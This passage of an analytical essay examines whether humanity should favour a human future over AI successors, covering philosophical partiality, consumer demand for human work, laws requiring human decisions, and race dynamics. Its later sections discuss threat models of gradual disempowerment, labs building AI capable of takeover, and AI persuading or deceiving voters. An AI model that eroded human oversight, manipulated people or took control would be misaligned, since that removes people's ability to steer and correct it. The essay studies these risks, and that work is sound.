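In *Rescuing conservatism* (2011), the Marxist philosopher G. A. Cohen defends a bias towards keeping valuable things even when something more valuable could replace them. His defence doesn't require people to have any relationship with what they protect. Pugh and colleagues illustrate it with the Great Pyramid of Giza. If builders could put up an even more magnificent pyramid, but only on the same spot, then on Cohen's view they may have sufficient reason to leave the old one alone, because people value it as the particular thing it is and not only for how good it is.

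People can also value something because of its relation to them, as a family might keep a shaky dining table because a beloved grandfather built it. Cohen thought humans were worth preserving both because they have a certain form of value and because "they are us". He would not even have wanted genetic engineers to remove all of humanity's bad features, because these are part of the creatures people cherish.

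Cohen's argument covers strangers more easily than Panickssery's, because a person can want the Great Pyramid to survive without having visited Egypt. Unlike McMahan's constraint against killing, it also applies if humanity ends because people stop having children, since languages, religions and the human species already exist and would be lost.

Cohen accepted that, despite this bias, a large enough improvement could justify replacing something valuable, though people should then lament what they had lost. *The Truth in Conservatism* (Harry, 2007) quotes and partly disagrees with a draft in which Cohen declined to say how large the improvement must be. Two people could therefore share Cohen's bias and still disagree about whether a particular AI was enough of an improvement.

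Someone who judges actions only by their results might not need the bias. Sass (2021), in *Value Conservatism and its Challenge to Consequentialism*, points out that such a person can explain many of Cohen's examples by counting a thing's historical significance as part of its value. A new pyramid would lack more than four thousand years of history, so the old one may have been more valuable all along. On this view, humanity's history also adds to its value, but a sufficiently good successor could outweigh that.

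Quigley (2024), in *Conservatism and Justified Attachment*, bases the bias on psychology instead. People become attached to things that are part of their lives, and breaking an attachment hurts, which is a reason to prefer what somebody is attached to. That reason would presumably fade if the attachment did. A generation that had grown up with AI in charge might be attached to AI, and would then have the same sort of reason to keep it. Cohen's version favours whatever valuable things exist at the time, so it too would count against putting humans back in charge once AI was shaping the future well.

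### Would less AI be better?

A preference for the present arrangement could be mere status quo bias. *The Reversal Test* (Bostrom and Ord, 2006) offers a way to check, using the example of a safe treatment that would raise human intelligence. Many people expect that this would have bad consequences overall, but few would want to lower intelligence instead. People who hold both views seem to believe that humans already have about the best level of intelligence. Only a few of the possible levels can be better than those just above and below them, so it would be a surprising coincidence if humans were at one of them. People who believe this need to explain why it is true, and if they can't, Bostrom and Ord suspect status quo bias.

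The same test applies to AI's influence. Suppose AI makes 10% of a city's important decisions, including who gets a loan and which X-rays a doctor examines first. A resident thinks that 15% would be worse. The test is to ask whether she thinks 5% would be better. If she does, she passes, because she isn't defending the present level. If she thinks 5% would also be worse, she has to explain why 10% is better than both.

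She might say that any change is disruptive. Bostrom and Ord accept that this can be a good answer. For example, the United States may be right to keep its traditional units even though the metric system is better. But a city goes through the disruption once, whereas the benefits continue. If the city would need two years to retrain its loan officers, that is a reason to change slowly or at a convenient time, but a poor reason never to change.

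The resident has a stronger reply if the change would be irreversible. The city could easily undo a cut in AI's share to 5%, but it might be unable to undo an increase if the officials who used to make those decisions had retired and nobody had learned their work. Suppose, for example, that the city now scores 50 points a year. With more AI, it would score either 80 or 30, with equal chances, and watching other cities for ten years would reveal which.

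| What the city does | Average total over 50 years |
|---|---|
| Never changes | 2,500 |
| Changes now, with no way back | 2,750 |
| Waits ten years, then changes only if it would help | 3,100 |
| Changes now, and goes back after a year if the result is bad | 3,240 |

The city should try more AI immediately if it can go back later. Otherwise it should wait, even though changing now is a good bet on average. Irreversibility is therefore a reason to delay, but it doesn't show that 10% is the best level. Waiting also helps only if the residents learn something in the meantime. If no other city tried more AI, they would know no more after ten years, and waiting would leave them slightly worse off than changing now.

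Succession would be the hardest change to undo. The reversal test is also less useful for changes that large, as Bostrom and Ord acknowledge in a footnote. It would be a coincidence if 10% were better than both 9% and 11%, but not if it were better than both 0% and 100%, because the best level could lie anywhere in between. So the resident may have good reason to refuse to let AI decide everything, even if she has none to refuse the next small increase. She might also want to stop before people lose the ability to take decisions back from AI, but then she should be willing to accept more AI until the city gets close to that point.

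Bostrom and Ord designed a second version, the double reversal test, to answer objections such as the difficulty of the transition. In their story, a poison in the water supply threatens to damage people's brains, so they take a treatment that permanently raises their intelligence by just enough to compensate. Years later, the poison disappears. People will now become more intelligent than they ever were, unless they poison themselves again. Doing that would be absurd, which suggests that raising intelligence would have been good even without the poison.

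A parallel story about AI is less convincing. Suppose a storm destroys half of a city's AI systems, and residents buy new ones to bring AI's share of decisions back up from 5% to 10%. Engineers later repair the old systems, so AI will make 15% of decisions unless someone switches the new ones off. Some residents might have come to like the new systems, but others would gladly switch them off, and this would not be absurd in the way that drinking poison is.

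Both tests also apply only to claims about which consequences are better. Panickssery can admit that the world would be better by an impartial measure with AI successors and still prefer humans, just as the father needn't prove that his son is the best possible boy. Bostrom and Ord describe an experiment in which students received either a mug or a bar of chocolate, and about 90% declined to swap. They accept that the students may have grown fond of their gifts, which would not be an error. Pugh and colleagues also cite Nebel's (2015) argument that a bias towards the status quo can be rational for someone who values things as Cohen did.

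### What loyalty permits

If any of these defences succeeds, it is at least permissible to favour humans, so someone who chooses a human future over a better AI one does nothing wrong. It is harder to show that people have a duty to favour humans, which would make it wrong to choose the AI future.

Some partiality is a duty. Parents owe their own children care that they don't owe to other people's, but they owe it because they are parents, not because they and their children belong to the same species. An elected minister has a similar duty to her citizens because she holds power on their behalf. Someone without such a duty could believe that AI would make better use of the future and betray no one, but it would be wrong for the minister to hand her citizens' future to AI because she privately believed this.

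People may prefer humans to AI, but they don't have to, so a woman who wants humanity to continue can't demand that her neighbour feel the same. He does nothing wrong if he hopes for AI successors, but he has no right to give up a future that is also hers.

Even if people are permitted or obliged to favour humans, that doesn't entitle them to mistreat AI. A mother may spend her savings on her daughter's education, but she may not steal another child's school fees. Likewise, people might be entitled to keep political power for themselves, but it would still be wrong to torment an AI that could suffer. The defenders of species loyalty take this view of animals. Williams regarded concern for other creatures as part of being humane. Grau finds the arguments against factory farming "utterly convincing" and accepts that a non-human animal could in some circumstances have a moral status equal to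 or higher than a human's.

The case for a human future is strongest before AIs with interests of their own exist, because declining to build a conscious successor deprives no existing being of anything. Once such AIs existed, they might have the same rights to life and liberty that Alexander would defend against the alien fleet, and they might ask for a share of power. Humans would then find it harder to justify keeping everything for themselves.

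Even then, partiality has limits. A man may save his brother instead of two strangers, but hardly instead of a million. If humans could prevent some enormous suffering only by letting AI replace them, refusing might simply be selfish. Declining to create extra happiness is easier to defend, because it leaves nobody to suffer.

Suppose a woman studies Shiller's argument and accepts that artificial beings would be happier than humans and kinder to one another. She agrees that a judge with no attachment to either group would choose them. She can still vote for a human future without contradicting herself or getting any fact wrong, because she never agreed to choose as that judge would. Her preference is considered, and more evidence of how good the successors would be needn't change it. Her neighbour, who cares how much happiness there is but not whose it is, can reasonably vote the other way.

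## Can customers, workers and laws keep roles for humans?

Customers who prefer humans to AI can act on that preference long before anyone votes on humanity's future. A mother can hire a human piano teacher for her daughter, even if an app would teach her for a tenth of the price. If enough customers do the same, piano teachers will keep their jobs after AI becomes cheaper and perhaps better at teaching. Much depends on how customers respond to falling AI prices, which could lead them to spend more on work done by people.

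### How cheap AI could raise spending on people

Suppose the woman spends $100 a month, half on human services such as the lessons and half on AI products such as computer games. The price of AI products then falls to a tenth of what it was, while human services cost the same. She can now buy the same games for $5, which frees $45. If she already has all the games she wants, she will spend most of that money on more lessons or a concert. If AI can also teach the piano nearly as well as a person, she may dismiss the teacher and spend almost everything on AI.

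Economists describe this difference with the elasticity of substitution, which measures how readily a buyer swaps one thing for another when their relative price changes. If human services become 1% more expensive relative to AI products, she buys about 0.5% less of them relative to AI products when the elasticity is 0.5, and about 2% less when it is 2. In the simplest model, the elasticity is the same at every price and she gives both kinds of purchase equal weight. The price of human services relative to AI products has risen tenfold, so for every dollar she spends on AI, she spends 10^(1 − elasticity) dollars on people. At an elasticity of 0.5 that is $3.16, which makes the human share of her budget about 76%.

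| Elasticity | Spending on human services | Spending on AI products | Amount of AI products she buys, compared with before |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | $76 | $24 | 4.8 times |
| 1 | $50 | $50 | 10 times |
| 2 | $9 | $91 | 18 times |

In every row, she began by spending half her money on people. Customers' current spending on human services is therefore a poor guide to what they will spend on them once AI is much cheaper.

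Nobody knows the long-run elasticity of substitution between human services and AI products. It is probably low for weddings and high for tax returns, and it may rise as AI learns to do more of what people do. Goldberg and Lam, who studied an online market for creative goods, told Stanford GSB that their results suggest AI's output is a substitute for human work. That hints at a high elasticity in that market but doesn't provide a figure for the whole economy.

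### Economists on the demand for people

In *Preparing for the (Non-Existent?) Future of Work* (2022), Korinek and Juelfs analysed a future in which ever more intelligent machines drive down wages until human labour is economically redundant. In slides from March 2023, they listed seven objections to that prediction. One was that customers may prefer human providers, and they called the jobs this would preserve "nostalgic". If the preference is nostalgia, the objection may weaken over time, because people who grow up without human waiters may not miss them.

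The economist Alex Imas, in *What will be scarce?*, is more hopeful. About 40% of American workers farmed in 1900 and fewer than 2% do today, because machines made food cheap and people spent the savings on other things. He expects AI to make most standardised products cheap too, so that people will spend more on what he calls the relational sector, where the human provider is part of what customers value. The richest fifth of American households spend 4.3 times as much as the poorest fifth overall, but the ratio is much larger for eating out, entertainment and education. Relational work isn't limited to the arts, since sectors such as care, teaching and hospitality employ nearly 50 million Americans.

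History offers some support. EIG's *AI and the Economics of the Human Touch* notes that hotels still hire pianists, although Edwin Votey invented a piano-playing machine in 1895. The United States has over 200,000 musicians and composers, more than at any time since 1850. It also has 1.9 million waiters, although restaurants have had ordering tablets for more than a decade. A reader replied that the population has grown much faster than the number of musicians, so there are only about half as many per head as in 1900. EIG also concedes that quality or cost can outweigh the human touch, as happened with the musicians who accompanied silent films.

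Forethought's *Is labor a luxury in the long run?* (2026), an essay by Philip Trammell, argues against the idea that people will spend a larger share of their income on human work as they get richer. Trammell expects AI to keep inventing new things to want, though he accepts that someone with a warehouse full of cars and clothes would rather have a concert ticket than a second warehouse. An economist in Mongolia in the year 1000, he writes, might have predicted that people would eventually have enough horses and cheese and spend the rest of their income on singers. As people became vastly richer, they instead bought new goods such as cars and smartphones.

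Services performed by people also take up the customer's time. Trammell argues that a rich passenger who prefers a driverless taxi won't take one with a driver, even for free, because she can make the journey only once. If AI entertainment becomes far better than anything on a stage, she will have to give up an evening of something she enjoys more to go to the theatre. A fixed elasticity leaves out both effects, so even a reliable estimate of it from today's markets could be misleading.

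Imas and Trammell disagree less than the titles of their work suggest. Imas accepts that labour's share of national income may fall, and Trammell thinks wages may rise even if it does. Suppose the economy grows twentyfold while workers' share of income falls from 60% to 6%. Total wages would double, but the owners of machines would receive nearly sixteen times as much as all workers together. Workers such as piano teachers could then live better than they do now but have far less influence over what the economy produces.

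### What buyers actually pay

In *Struggle Premium* (2026), 72.9% of respondents said they would pay more for human-made creative work than for AI's. But people don't always act on this preference. In Abel and Johnson's *AI Bias for Creative Writing* (2025), an experiment with 654 participants and real incentives, almost 40% said afterwards that they would have paid less for the same story if AI had written it, but their actual choices didn't match.

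In *Creative destruction*, Conlon and Schwardmann (2026) built a small market to test the preference with money. Participants improved simple computer games by giving instructions to an AI coding agent. For comparison, an AI wrote the instructions by itself but could not test the game or revise it. Buyers then stated the most they would pay to play a redesigned game for at least a minute instead of the basic one. A random price decided whether they bought it, so they had no reason to misstate its value to them.

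In the first study, buyers would pay an average of 47 cents for the AI's games and 37 cents for human designers' games. Professional game developers, graphic designers and content creators also did worse than the AI. Both amateurs and professionals expected to beat the AI until they read its ideas.

Across the studies, buyers who didn't know whether a person or an AI had designed each game would pay 6.8 cents more for the AI's games, and buyers who knew would pay 6.0 cents more. The 0.8-cent difference is too small to distinguish from chance. Telling buyers that their money would go to the human designer made no difference either. These buyers were spending their own earnings, so this is stronger evidence than the 2023 experiment in which a label raised a hypothetical price for experts' advertisements by about 20%.

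But a minute of an anonymous stranger's game is very different from a lesson with a piano teacher. Conlon and Schwardmann acknowledge that familiarity between buyers and producers might matter more than a label, and they doubt how far their results apply to music or books. *Human-Provenance Verification should be Treated as Labor Infrastructure in AI-Saturated Markets* (McGurk and Khachaturov, 2026) reports that people at auctions bid less for art prints they believed AI had helped to make, even if its part was minimal, which suggests that the kind of product does matter.

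Imas, who ran these auctions with Graelin Mandel, reports that being the only copy added 44% to the value of a human-made print and 21% to that of an AI-generated one. A human-made print that would sell for $100 as one of many copies would sell for $144 as the only copy, while an AI-generated one would sell for $121. These figures measure what buyers pay for exclusivity, not how much more they pay for human art than for AI art. Still, they suggest a reason to prefer the human print, because bidders seemed to think an AI could always make another.

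### Knowing who did the work, and paying for it

Buyers can reward human work only if they can recognise it. In Conlon and Schwardmann's experiment, buyers who saw no labels put the chance that a person had designed a game at 59% for AI-designed games and 58% for human-designed ones. Art lovers may be no better at recognising human work. *Beauty Is Human* (2026) found that people tend to credit the works they like to humans, so buyers could pay a premium for an AI's work in the belief that a person made it.

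If sellers can lie about whether a human made their products, honest sellers may have to leave the market, even if every buyer prefers human work. Suppose buyers would pay $100 for a portrait by a human and $20 for one by AI, but can't tell them apart. If humans painted half the portraits on sale, a buyer will pay about $60 for any of them. Painters who need $80 per portrait to make a living stop selling, so the proportion of AI portraits rises and the price falls further towards $20, until nobody can make a living by painting portraits.

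Suspicion of AI use also harms honest sellers. *Is This Book AI-Generated?* (2026) describes Amazon as a market where readers can suspect any book of being written by AI because nobody has verified who wrote it. McGurk and Khachaturov therefore want verification to protect workers' bargaining power as well as reassure customers. They expect that human work could fetch a high price but still support only a few people.

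Someone also has to pay the extra cost of employing a person. A café might serve 300 customers a day and be able to save $120 a day by replacing its barista with a machine. If every customer will pay 40 cents more to be served by a person, the barista keeps her job. If only 100 of them care, each must pay $1.20 more, and some will decide it isn't worth that much to them.

Customers also need money to spend. *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) argues that the economy responds to consumers because they have income, which most of them earn by working. If AI takes most of that work, fewer parents will be able to afford piano lessons, even if they like the teacher. Redistribution could replace the lost wages, as EIG proposes, but then demand for services provided by people would depend on the politics of redistribution as well as on customers' preferences.

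Finally, many buyers are businesses, which usually care only about output. A diner may want a human waiter, but she is unlikely to ask who did the restaurant's accounts. A translator who earns a tenth of her income from novels and the rest from instruction manuals could lose 90% of her income even if every reader of fiction kept choosing human translators. Trammell doubts that people have a strong preference about who works deep in the supply chain. Competition between firms can add to the loss of human work.

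### Workers who hide their AI

Workers who want to keep their jobs also have some say in how much AI does, since they often decide whether to use it. Almog (*Barriers to AI Adoption*, 2025) tested whether they decide differently when someone is watching. He hired 450 American freelancers to categorise images for $10. They answered, saw an AI's recommendation, and could then change their answer. The best-rated 30% would be invited back at double the pay, on the advice of a human resources specialist.

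Some freelancers knew that the specialist would see only their accuracy, while others knew that the specialist would also see how often they had switched to the AI's answer. When their use of AI was private, workers switched 30.5% of the time and got 79.1% of answers right, compared with 26.2% and 76.4% when it was visible. Workers whose AI use was visible spent about 10% longer on their first answers, but those answers were no more accurate.

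The workers all knew that the specialist had been told to rate them only on how accurate they would be in another session with the same AI. Assuring some workers that the specialist knew of their strong records didn't help. They seem to have feared looking unsure of their own judgment. When Almog let workers choose a trait to highlight in public feedback, more than twice as many chose confidence in their judgment when the feedback would also reveal how much they had used AI than when it wouldn't.

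Their fear had some basis. Almog later asked returning workers to rate others, and paid them according to the accuracy of the worker they were then paired with. The raters still marked people down for relying on AI. Following three more of its recommendations lowered a worker's rating slightly more than getting one answer wrong.

People who avoid AI in front of an evaluator may therefore use it freely in private. An employer who watches for AI use, or a researcher who asks about it, will probably underestimate how much people want to use it. *The Fabricated Front* (2026) describes workers who discuss AI openly with colleagues but hide it from managers, and a teacher of young children who deletes telltale dashes from AI-written observations. In *Better Ask for Forgiveness than Permission* (2026), 16 freelancers (39% of those interviewed) would disclose AI use to a client only if asked, and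 three wouldn't disclose it at all, so a client who pays extra for a human freelancer may still get AI work.

The stigma of using AI may also fade. *Where AI Use Is Normalized, Author Seniority but Not AI Disclosure Biases* (2026) found that reviewers who used AI coding tools themselves did not detectably penalize programmers for disclosing that AI had helped with their code. If the same becomes true in other professions, workers will have less reason to hide their use of AI, which would help customers who want to know, but workers will also have one less reason to do the work themselves.

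The jobs that customers protect aren't always the ones workers would choose. Ranjit, Zhou and colleagues (2026) found in *Are We Automating the Joy Out of Work?* that AI seems more likely to affect tasks that workers associate with freedom, creativity or happiness than tasks built on relationships and meeting people. In Conlon and Schwardmann's market, about 81% of designers were at least moderately proud of their games, but buyers preferred the AI's games. Care work is less exposed to AI and employs a growing number of people, but according to Economics of AI, this growth hasn't brought better pay or conditions.

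### Laws that require a human

Workers can bargain for rules instead of relying on customers. McGurk and Khachaturov cite the Writers Guild of America West, a union of screenwriters, whose contract requires disclosure of AI material and limits how far studios can make writers use AI. A law can require a human even where everyone involved would have accepted a machine. *What will remain for people to do* distinguishes tasks people would simply prefer a human to do from tasks that may need a human's moral judgment, and the main legal protections concern decisions of the second kind.

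The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation gives people a right not to be subject to decisions based solely on automated processing that have legal or similarly significant effects on them, such as when a bank lets software alone refuse a mortgage. Exceptions include decisions that are necessary for a contract or that the person has explicitly consented to. Even in these cases, the person can ask for a human to intervene and can contest the decision. The consent exception partly leaves the human role to individual preference, since an applicant in a hurry may agree to an automated decision to get a faster answer.

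The EU's AI Act requires AI systems for uses it classes as high-risk, such as hiring and credit scoring, to be designed so that people can understand their limits, override their output and stop them. It doesn't generally require a human to make each decision. The design requirements were due to start in August 2026, but an amendment has postponed them to 2 December 2027 for most high-risk uses and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. California's legislators have pursued a narrower rule that would bar employers from relying on software alone to fire someone.

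Laws requiring human involvement protect a role more reliably than customers do, because employers can't lawfully ignore them to save money. But it is much easier to check that a human took part than that she affected the outcome.

### A job without a say

Suppose a bank's software assesses 400 loan applications a day, and the bank employs one officer to approve its decisions. In an eight-hour day without breaks, she has 72 seconds for each. Her manager will question her if she overrides the software and the borrower defaults, but nobody will blame her for following it when it is wrong. The software therefore decides who gets a loan, even though the officer is paid to sign every one.

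In December 2023, the EU's Court of Justice ruled that a credit score can itself count as an automated decision if a lender relies heavily on it. A bank therefore can't be sure of avoiding the EU's limits on automated decisions by having an employee pass on the result. To have real influence, a loan officer would need enough time and information to reach her own view, and the power to overrule the score without being punished. A bank could roughly measure her influence by how often she changes a decision, though a good officer working with excellent software would rarely need to.

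People don't necessarily improve decisions by overruling AI more often, either. Almog's freelancers followed the AI less often when an evaluator was watching, and they made more mistakes. If regulators judged the loan officer by how often she overruled the software, she might do it to look independent and deny some applicants loans they should have had.

Professionals such as doctors and lawyers have a stronger position, because licensing rules often make a human answerable for the work even when AI helps with it. McGurk and Khachaturov call this "accountability labor" and name "liability laundering" as its main risk. A hospital might employ a doctor mainly to take the blame for its software's decisions. Her patients would still benefit from having a human to complain to, but they would be wrong to think she had chosen their treatment.

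Some jobs may survive because they matter little. *A Yale economist says AGI won't automate most jobs* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports the argument that many jobs won't be worth automating, even if AI could do them. A town could then have full employment, with residents waiting tables and teaching piano for neighbors who are glad to have a person do it, while AI decided which businesses got loans and where the roads went.

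## Could AI displace people even if most would refuse?

The residents of that town might have voted against letting AI choose their roads and borrowers, if anyone had asked them. But their opposition would matter only if they could act on it together, while they still objected and could still reverse the change, and any of these conditions could fail.

### Rivals who don't trust each other

Suppose two countries must each decide whether to keep people in charge of their armies and economies or hand control to AI, which makes decisions faster. The scores are invented, and higher is better.

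| | B keeps control | B hands over |
|---|---|---|
| A keeps control | A gets 3, B gets 3 | A gets 1, B gets 4 |
| A hands over | A gets 4, B gets 1 | A gets 2, B gets 2 |

This is a prisoner's dilemma. Whatever B does, A scores one point more by handing over control, and the same is true for B. Both therefore hand over control and score 2, although every citizen of both countries would prefer the 3 that each country would score if both kept control.

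Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, expect something like this displacement in defence, since an army without AI would be no match for one with it. They also expect rivalry to make leaders reckless. Before the first atomic test, the physicist Arthur Compton would accept at most a three-in-a-million chance that the bomb would ignite the atmosphere. A government that fears falling behind might accept a more than one-in-ten chance of losing control of its AI.

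A big enough risk of disaster also changes the scores. If handing over had a 30% chance of ending in a disaster worth 0, handing over alone would be worth 2.8 on average, less than the 3 each country gets when both keep control. A country that trusted its rival to keep control would then do the same. But if its rival had already handed over, it would still do better by handing over too, so each country would need good evidence of what the other was doing.

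Repetition also discourages handing over. If the countries face the same choice every year, and neither will trust the other again after a betrayal, handing over first gains a point this year and loses one in every later year. That makes sense only if a government hardly cares about the future or expects a lead so decisive that there will be no later rounds. Many people expect superintelligence to bring such a lead.

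A penalty worth more than one point would also remove the temptation. Hendrycks and colleagues think one already exists, because a state that tried to dominate others with AI could expect them to hack or even bomb its data centres. This might deter a state from rushing to build superintelligence. It would do little to stop a country from letting AI run its tax office one year and its power stations the next, because rivals would have no obvious moment to attack.

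A country may also lose less by holding back than the table assumes. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* puts Chinese laboratories six or seven months behind American ones, and estimates that they would be 13 or 14 months behind if they couldn't learn from American work. If American companies held each new model back for six months, Chinese laboratories would have six months' less progress to copy, and the gap might barely change. Limits on computing power would shrink the American lead but probably not eliminate it.

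Companies are in a similar position. Anthropic reported in September 2026 that Claude "leads" 26% of the company's AI research and development, up from under 1% in February. People supervise this work, so Anthropic could still take it back. The figure is based on ratings by Anthropic's own models, but it shows how fast a company can delegate the work it regards as most important. Competition is probably part of the reason. *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement signed by 1,171 employees of leading AI companies, describes "intense competitive pressure" on each company not to slow down alone. Without rivals, Anthropic might have delegated just as much to save its researchers' time, but it would have found it easier to stop.

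### Firms that delegate and grow

Control can also pass to AI without any firm changing its mind. Imagine 100 firms of equal size. Five let AI make their decisions, and the other 95 refuse on principle. If the five grow 10% a year relative to the rest, they will hold half the market after about 31 years. (The refusers start out 19 times as large, and 1.1³¹ is about 19.) After another 31 years, the five will hold 95%. With an advantage of 50% a year, they will reach half the market in about seven years.

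There are reasons to expect such an advantage. *Gradual Disempowerment* points out that a human expert takes years to train, whereas a firm can run as many copies of an AI as its computers can handle. Employers also have to follow rules on minimum wages, safety and social security contributions for human workers, and few equivalent rules apply to AI.

The calculation assumes that the advantage lasts for decades, but few business advantages last that long. The 95 firms might get most of the benefit by taking AI's advice while keeping the final say. The five might all rely on the same AI and make the same expensive mistake at the same time. Customers and laws can also favour firms run by people, but only as far as customers will pay for this and inspectors can check it.

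A government could remove the advantage of replacing people with AI by requiring every firm to leave certain decisions to humans. Whether voters would demand this in time depends on how fast AI displaces people. Americans elect a Congress every two years, so they would have about 15 chances in 31 years but only three in seven. A national law also wouldn't bind foreign firms, which could still outcompete domestic ones.

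### Steps that each look sensible

In *The Puzzle of the Self-Torturer* (1990), the philosopher Warren Quinn imagined a man fitted with a device that passes an electric current through his body. It has 1,001 settings, starting at zero. Once a week he may turn it up by one setting, a change too small for him to feel, and receive $10,000. He can never turn it down. Every week he has a good reason to take the money, yet he ends up in such pain that he would gladly give back his fortune to return to zero.

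A bank might delegate in the same way, letting software approve loans of up to $1,000, then up to $2,000, and so on. Each increase saves money and no customer notices. Software could end up controlling lending in its town without anyone at the bank deciding that it should.

Theodore Kaczynski, who killed three people with homemade bombs, made a similar argument about machines in general. He thought humanity might "drift into a position of such dependence on the machines" that it could no longer realistically reject their decisions, and that switching them off would then be suicidal. He didn't expect people to give machines power deliberately, or machines to seize it. Bill Joy, a co-founder of Sun Microsystems, quoted the passage in *Why the Future Doesn't Need Us* (2000). Kaczynski had badly injured a friend of Joy's with one of his bombs, and Joy considered him criminally insane, but reluctantly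 saw some merit in the reasoning.

People can become dependent on AI before it is good enough to justify relying on it. *Gradual Disempowerment* argues that people stop investing in skills they expect AI to take over. Suppose medical students avoid radiology because they think software will soon read every scan. Ten years later, hospitals can't find enough radiologists, so they have to use the software whether or not it is better than a radiologist.

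Quinn's solution was for the man to choose a reasonable stopping point before he begins and keep to it, even though one more step will always look harmless. A public could do the same by choosing in advance which decisions AI must never make alone. Many people already have such limits in mind, like the participants in the Global Dialogues who would never let AI set a criminal sentence. Unlike Quinn's man, people can also undo a step. The bank can hire loan officers again while somebody still knows how to do the job, so a limit that turns out slightly too generous needn't be a disaster.

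Sahoo (2026), in *Policy Myopia as a Mechanism of Gradual Disempowerment in Post-AGI Governance*, doubts that ordinary safeguards would hold. In a simulation of institutions that use very advanced AI, people's ability to challenge the AI's decisions fell beyond recovery within 15 to 20 years. Safeguards such as a formal right to contest decisions delayed this to 25 to 35 years. Sahoo built the model on the assumption that lost ability becomes very hard to rebuild below a certain threshold, so these figures illustrate the worry but aren't independent evidence for it. Sahoo's proposed remedy, which is more useful, is to protect the budgets of institutions that plan for the long term and to ensure that some important decisions are still made slowly by humans, because people lose the ability to deliberate if they never practise it.

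### A few people acting for everyone

Suppose 20 laboratories could each build an AI capable of taking over, and each has a 5% chance of going ahead against most people's wishes. If they decide independently, the chance that all 20 hold back is 0.95 to the 20th power, or about 36%, so the chance that at least one goes ahead is about 64%. With 100 laboratories, the chance that at least one does would be over 99%.

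Even if all 20 mean well and try to estimate the danger honestly, the one that underestimates it most is the most likely to go ahead. Nick Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg called this the unilateralist's curse in 2016. For the same reason, even a few successionists could matter if they work in the right places.

Something like this has happened in genetics. Most scientists agreed that nobody should yet try to create babies with edited genes, but in 2018 the Chinese researcher He Jiankui announced that he had done so. A Chinese court then sent him to prison for three years, and his defection did not lead many others to do the same.

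The 64% also depends heavily on the decisions being independent, but laboratories watch one another and read the same research. If they all reacted to the evidence in exactly the same way, there would be a 5% chance that they all went ahead, and otherwise none would. Governments can also reduce the number of actors. Hendrycks and colleagues want states to track advanced AI chips so that terrorists and rogue governments can't get them. If only four organisations had enough chips, the chance that at least one went ahead would fall to about 19%. But those four would be very powerful, and most people would have even less say over what they did.

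A laboratory that tried to replace people with AI might not succeed, because its AI would face governments and other companies with powerful AI of their own. How well they could protect people would depend on how far ahead the laboratory's AI was.

### Changing what people want

AI could also persuade the majority to stop refusing, and it can evidently get people to act as well as agree. *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (Hackenburg et al., June 2026) reports that AI was more persuasive than champion debaters and nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising donations of real money.

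This doesn't show that AI could talk people into being replaced. A donor gives up a known sum once, for a purpose most people already approve of. Someone who agreed to let AI govern her country would give up far more, perhaps permanently. She would also hear from opponents, who could use AI to persuade her too.

Even if AI won over a majority, it would be unclear whether they had consented. Suppose a woman votes for government by AI after talking to a chatbot. Her vote reflects a considered preference if the chatbot told her the truth and raised an argument she had never considered, and if she would still agree after hearing the best replies. It doesn't if the chatbot falsely told her that every neighbouring country had already done the same. Counting how many people changed their minds would not distinguish between these cases.

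Preferences can also change slowly, without anyone trying to persuade people. *Gradual Disempowerment* observes that AI can supply patience and affection that many people don't get from others, and that some people are already trying to reduce the stigma of romantic relationships with AI. Claude's users gave above-average ratings to conversations that risked distorting their beliefs or values. People who grow up with AI companions might not want to limit what AI controls.

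However, the technology and culture people grow up with partly shape all their preferences, and that alone doesn't make those preferences less their own. There is also little sign so far that familiarity makes people give in to AI. Swiss adults, for instance, became warier of decisions by AI as ChatGPT spread.

### Economy, culture and state

Jan Kulveit and five colleagues combine several of these pressures in *Gradual Disempowerment*. They argue that large institutions serve people partly because people steer them deliberately, by voting and choosing what to buy, and partly because the institutions need people to function, which was Ball's point about rulers. They suggest that this need may matter more than deliberate steering, though it is easy to overlook because nobody has ever seen an economy or a state that could do without people. In the United States, wages account for about 60%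 of national income and consumer spending for about 70%.

If AI does the work instead of people, institutions can drift away from what people want. States that live on oil revenue are a partial precedent, because they depend less on taxpayers and can more easily ignore them. Culture would change too. Ideologies that ruined their followers have tended to die out with them, but such an ideology might survive much longer if AI systems could keep spreading it.

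The paper argues that a failing institution could weaken the others that might be expected to correct it, such as a state that protects workers from the economy. Firms that profit from replacing people can spend the profits on lobbying and advertising, which makes the next replacement easier. The remedies can also create new dependence. If AI took most jobs and the government paid everybody an income, people would be able to eat, but they would depend on a government that no longer needed them.

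In the milder version of this outcome, people are prosperous and their art may even flourish, but they have little influence over how society develops. The paper compares this with the position of many Indigenous cultures in North America, which are in some ways more vibrant than ever but marginal within modern states. In the harsher version, AI-run businesses outbid people for land and energy until some people can't afford necessities.

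Norway weakens the comparison with oil states. It has earned enormous sums from oil and is still a thriving democracy, probably because it was one before it found the oil. This suggests that strong institutions can survive when a government no longer needs its people's money. But Norway still needs its people as workers, officials and soldiers, so its example doesn't show whether democracy would survive if AI filled those roles too.

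AI could also give citizens more political influence. A voter with a loyal AI could have it read the whole budget, check how her representative voted and find thousands of others who share her complaint. *Gradual Disempowerment* argues that loyal AI systems are not enough, because competition would still push institutions to remove people who slow them down. That may be true, but the paper doesn't show that well-informed voters would fail to stop institutions from doing so.

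*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) argues that a long causal chain needs separate evidence for every link. Here, evidence that people are delegating more is not evidence that they will lose the means to reverse it. *Gradual Disempowerment* proposes measurements that would help, such as the fraction of major corporate decisions that AI mostly makes. Anthropic's 26% is an early figure of this kind, though it covers only research at one company.

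### What would make the loss permanent

Sienicki and Sienicki define permanent human disempowerment as losing both meaningful influence over civilisation's direction and every realistic way of regaining it. People could be numerous and rich and still be permanently disempowered. They could also delegate a great deal to AI without reaching that point, as long as they could change the AI's goals, replace it or take back its authority.

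The paper distinguishes the influence people have now, on a scale from 0 to 1, from the probability that they will keep or regain it once a dangerous process has begun. Two imaginary towns illustrate the difference. In Eastham, AI makes nearly every decision, but the council keeps trained staff who run everything without it for one week a year. In Westham, people still make half the decisions, but the last engineers who understand the water system are about to retire, and the council can't cancel its contract with the AI's supplier. People in Eastham have less influence today but a much better chance of recovering it, so judging the towns only by how much they have delegated would wrongly suggest that Eastham is at greater risk.

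Sienicki and Sienicki also show why an estimate of the danger mustn't count only disasters. They divide the total probability of a permanent loss (which for them includes extinction and irreversible collapse) into two parts:

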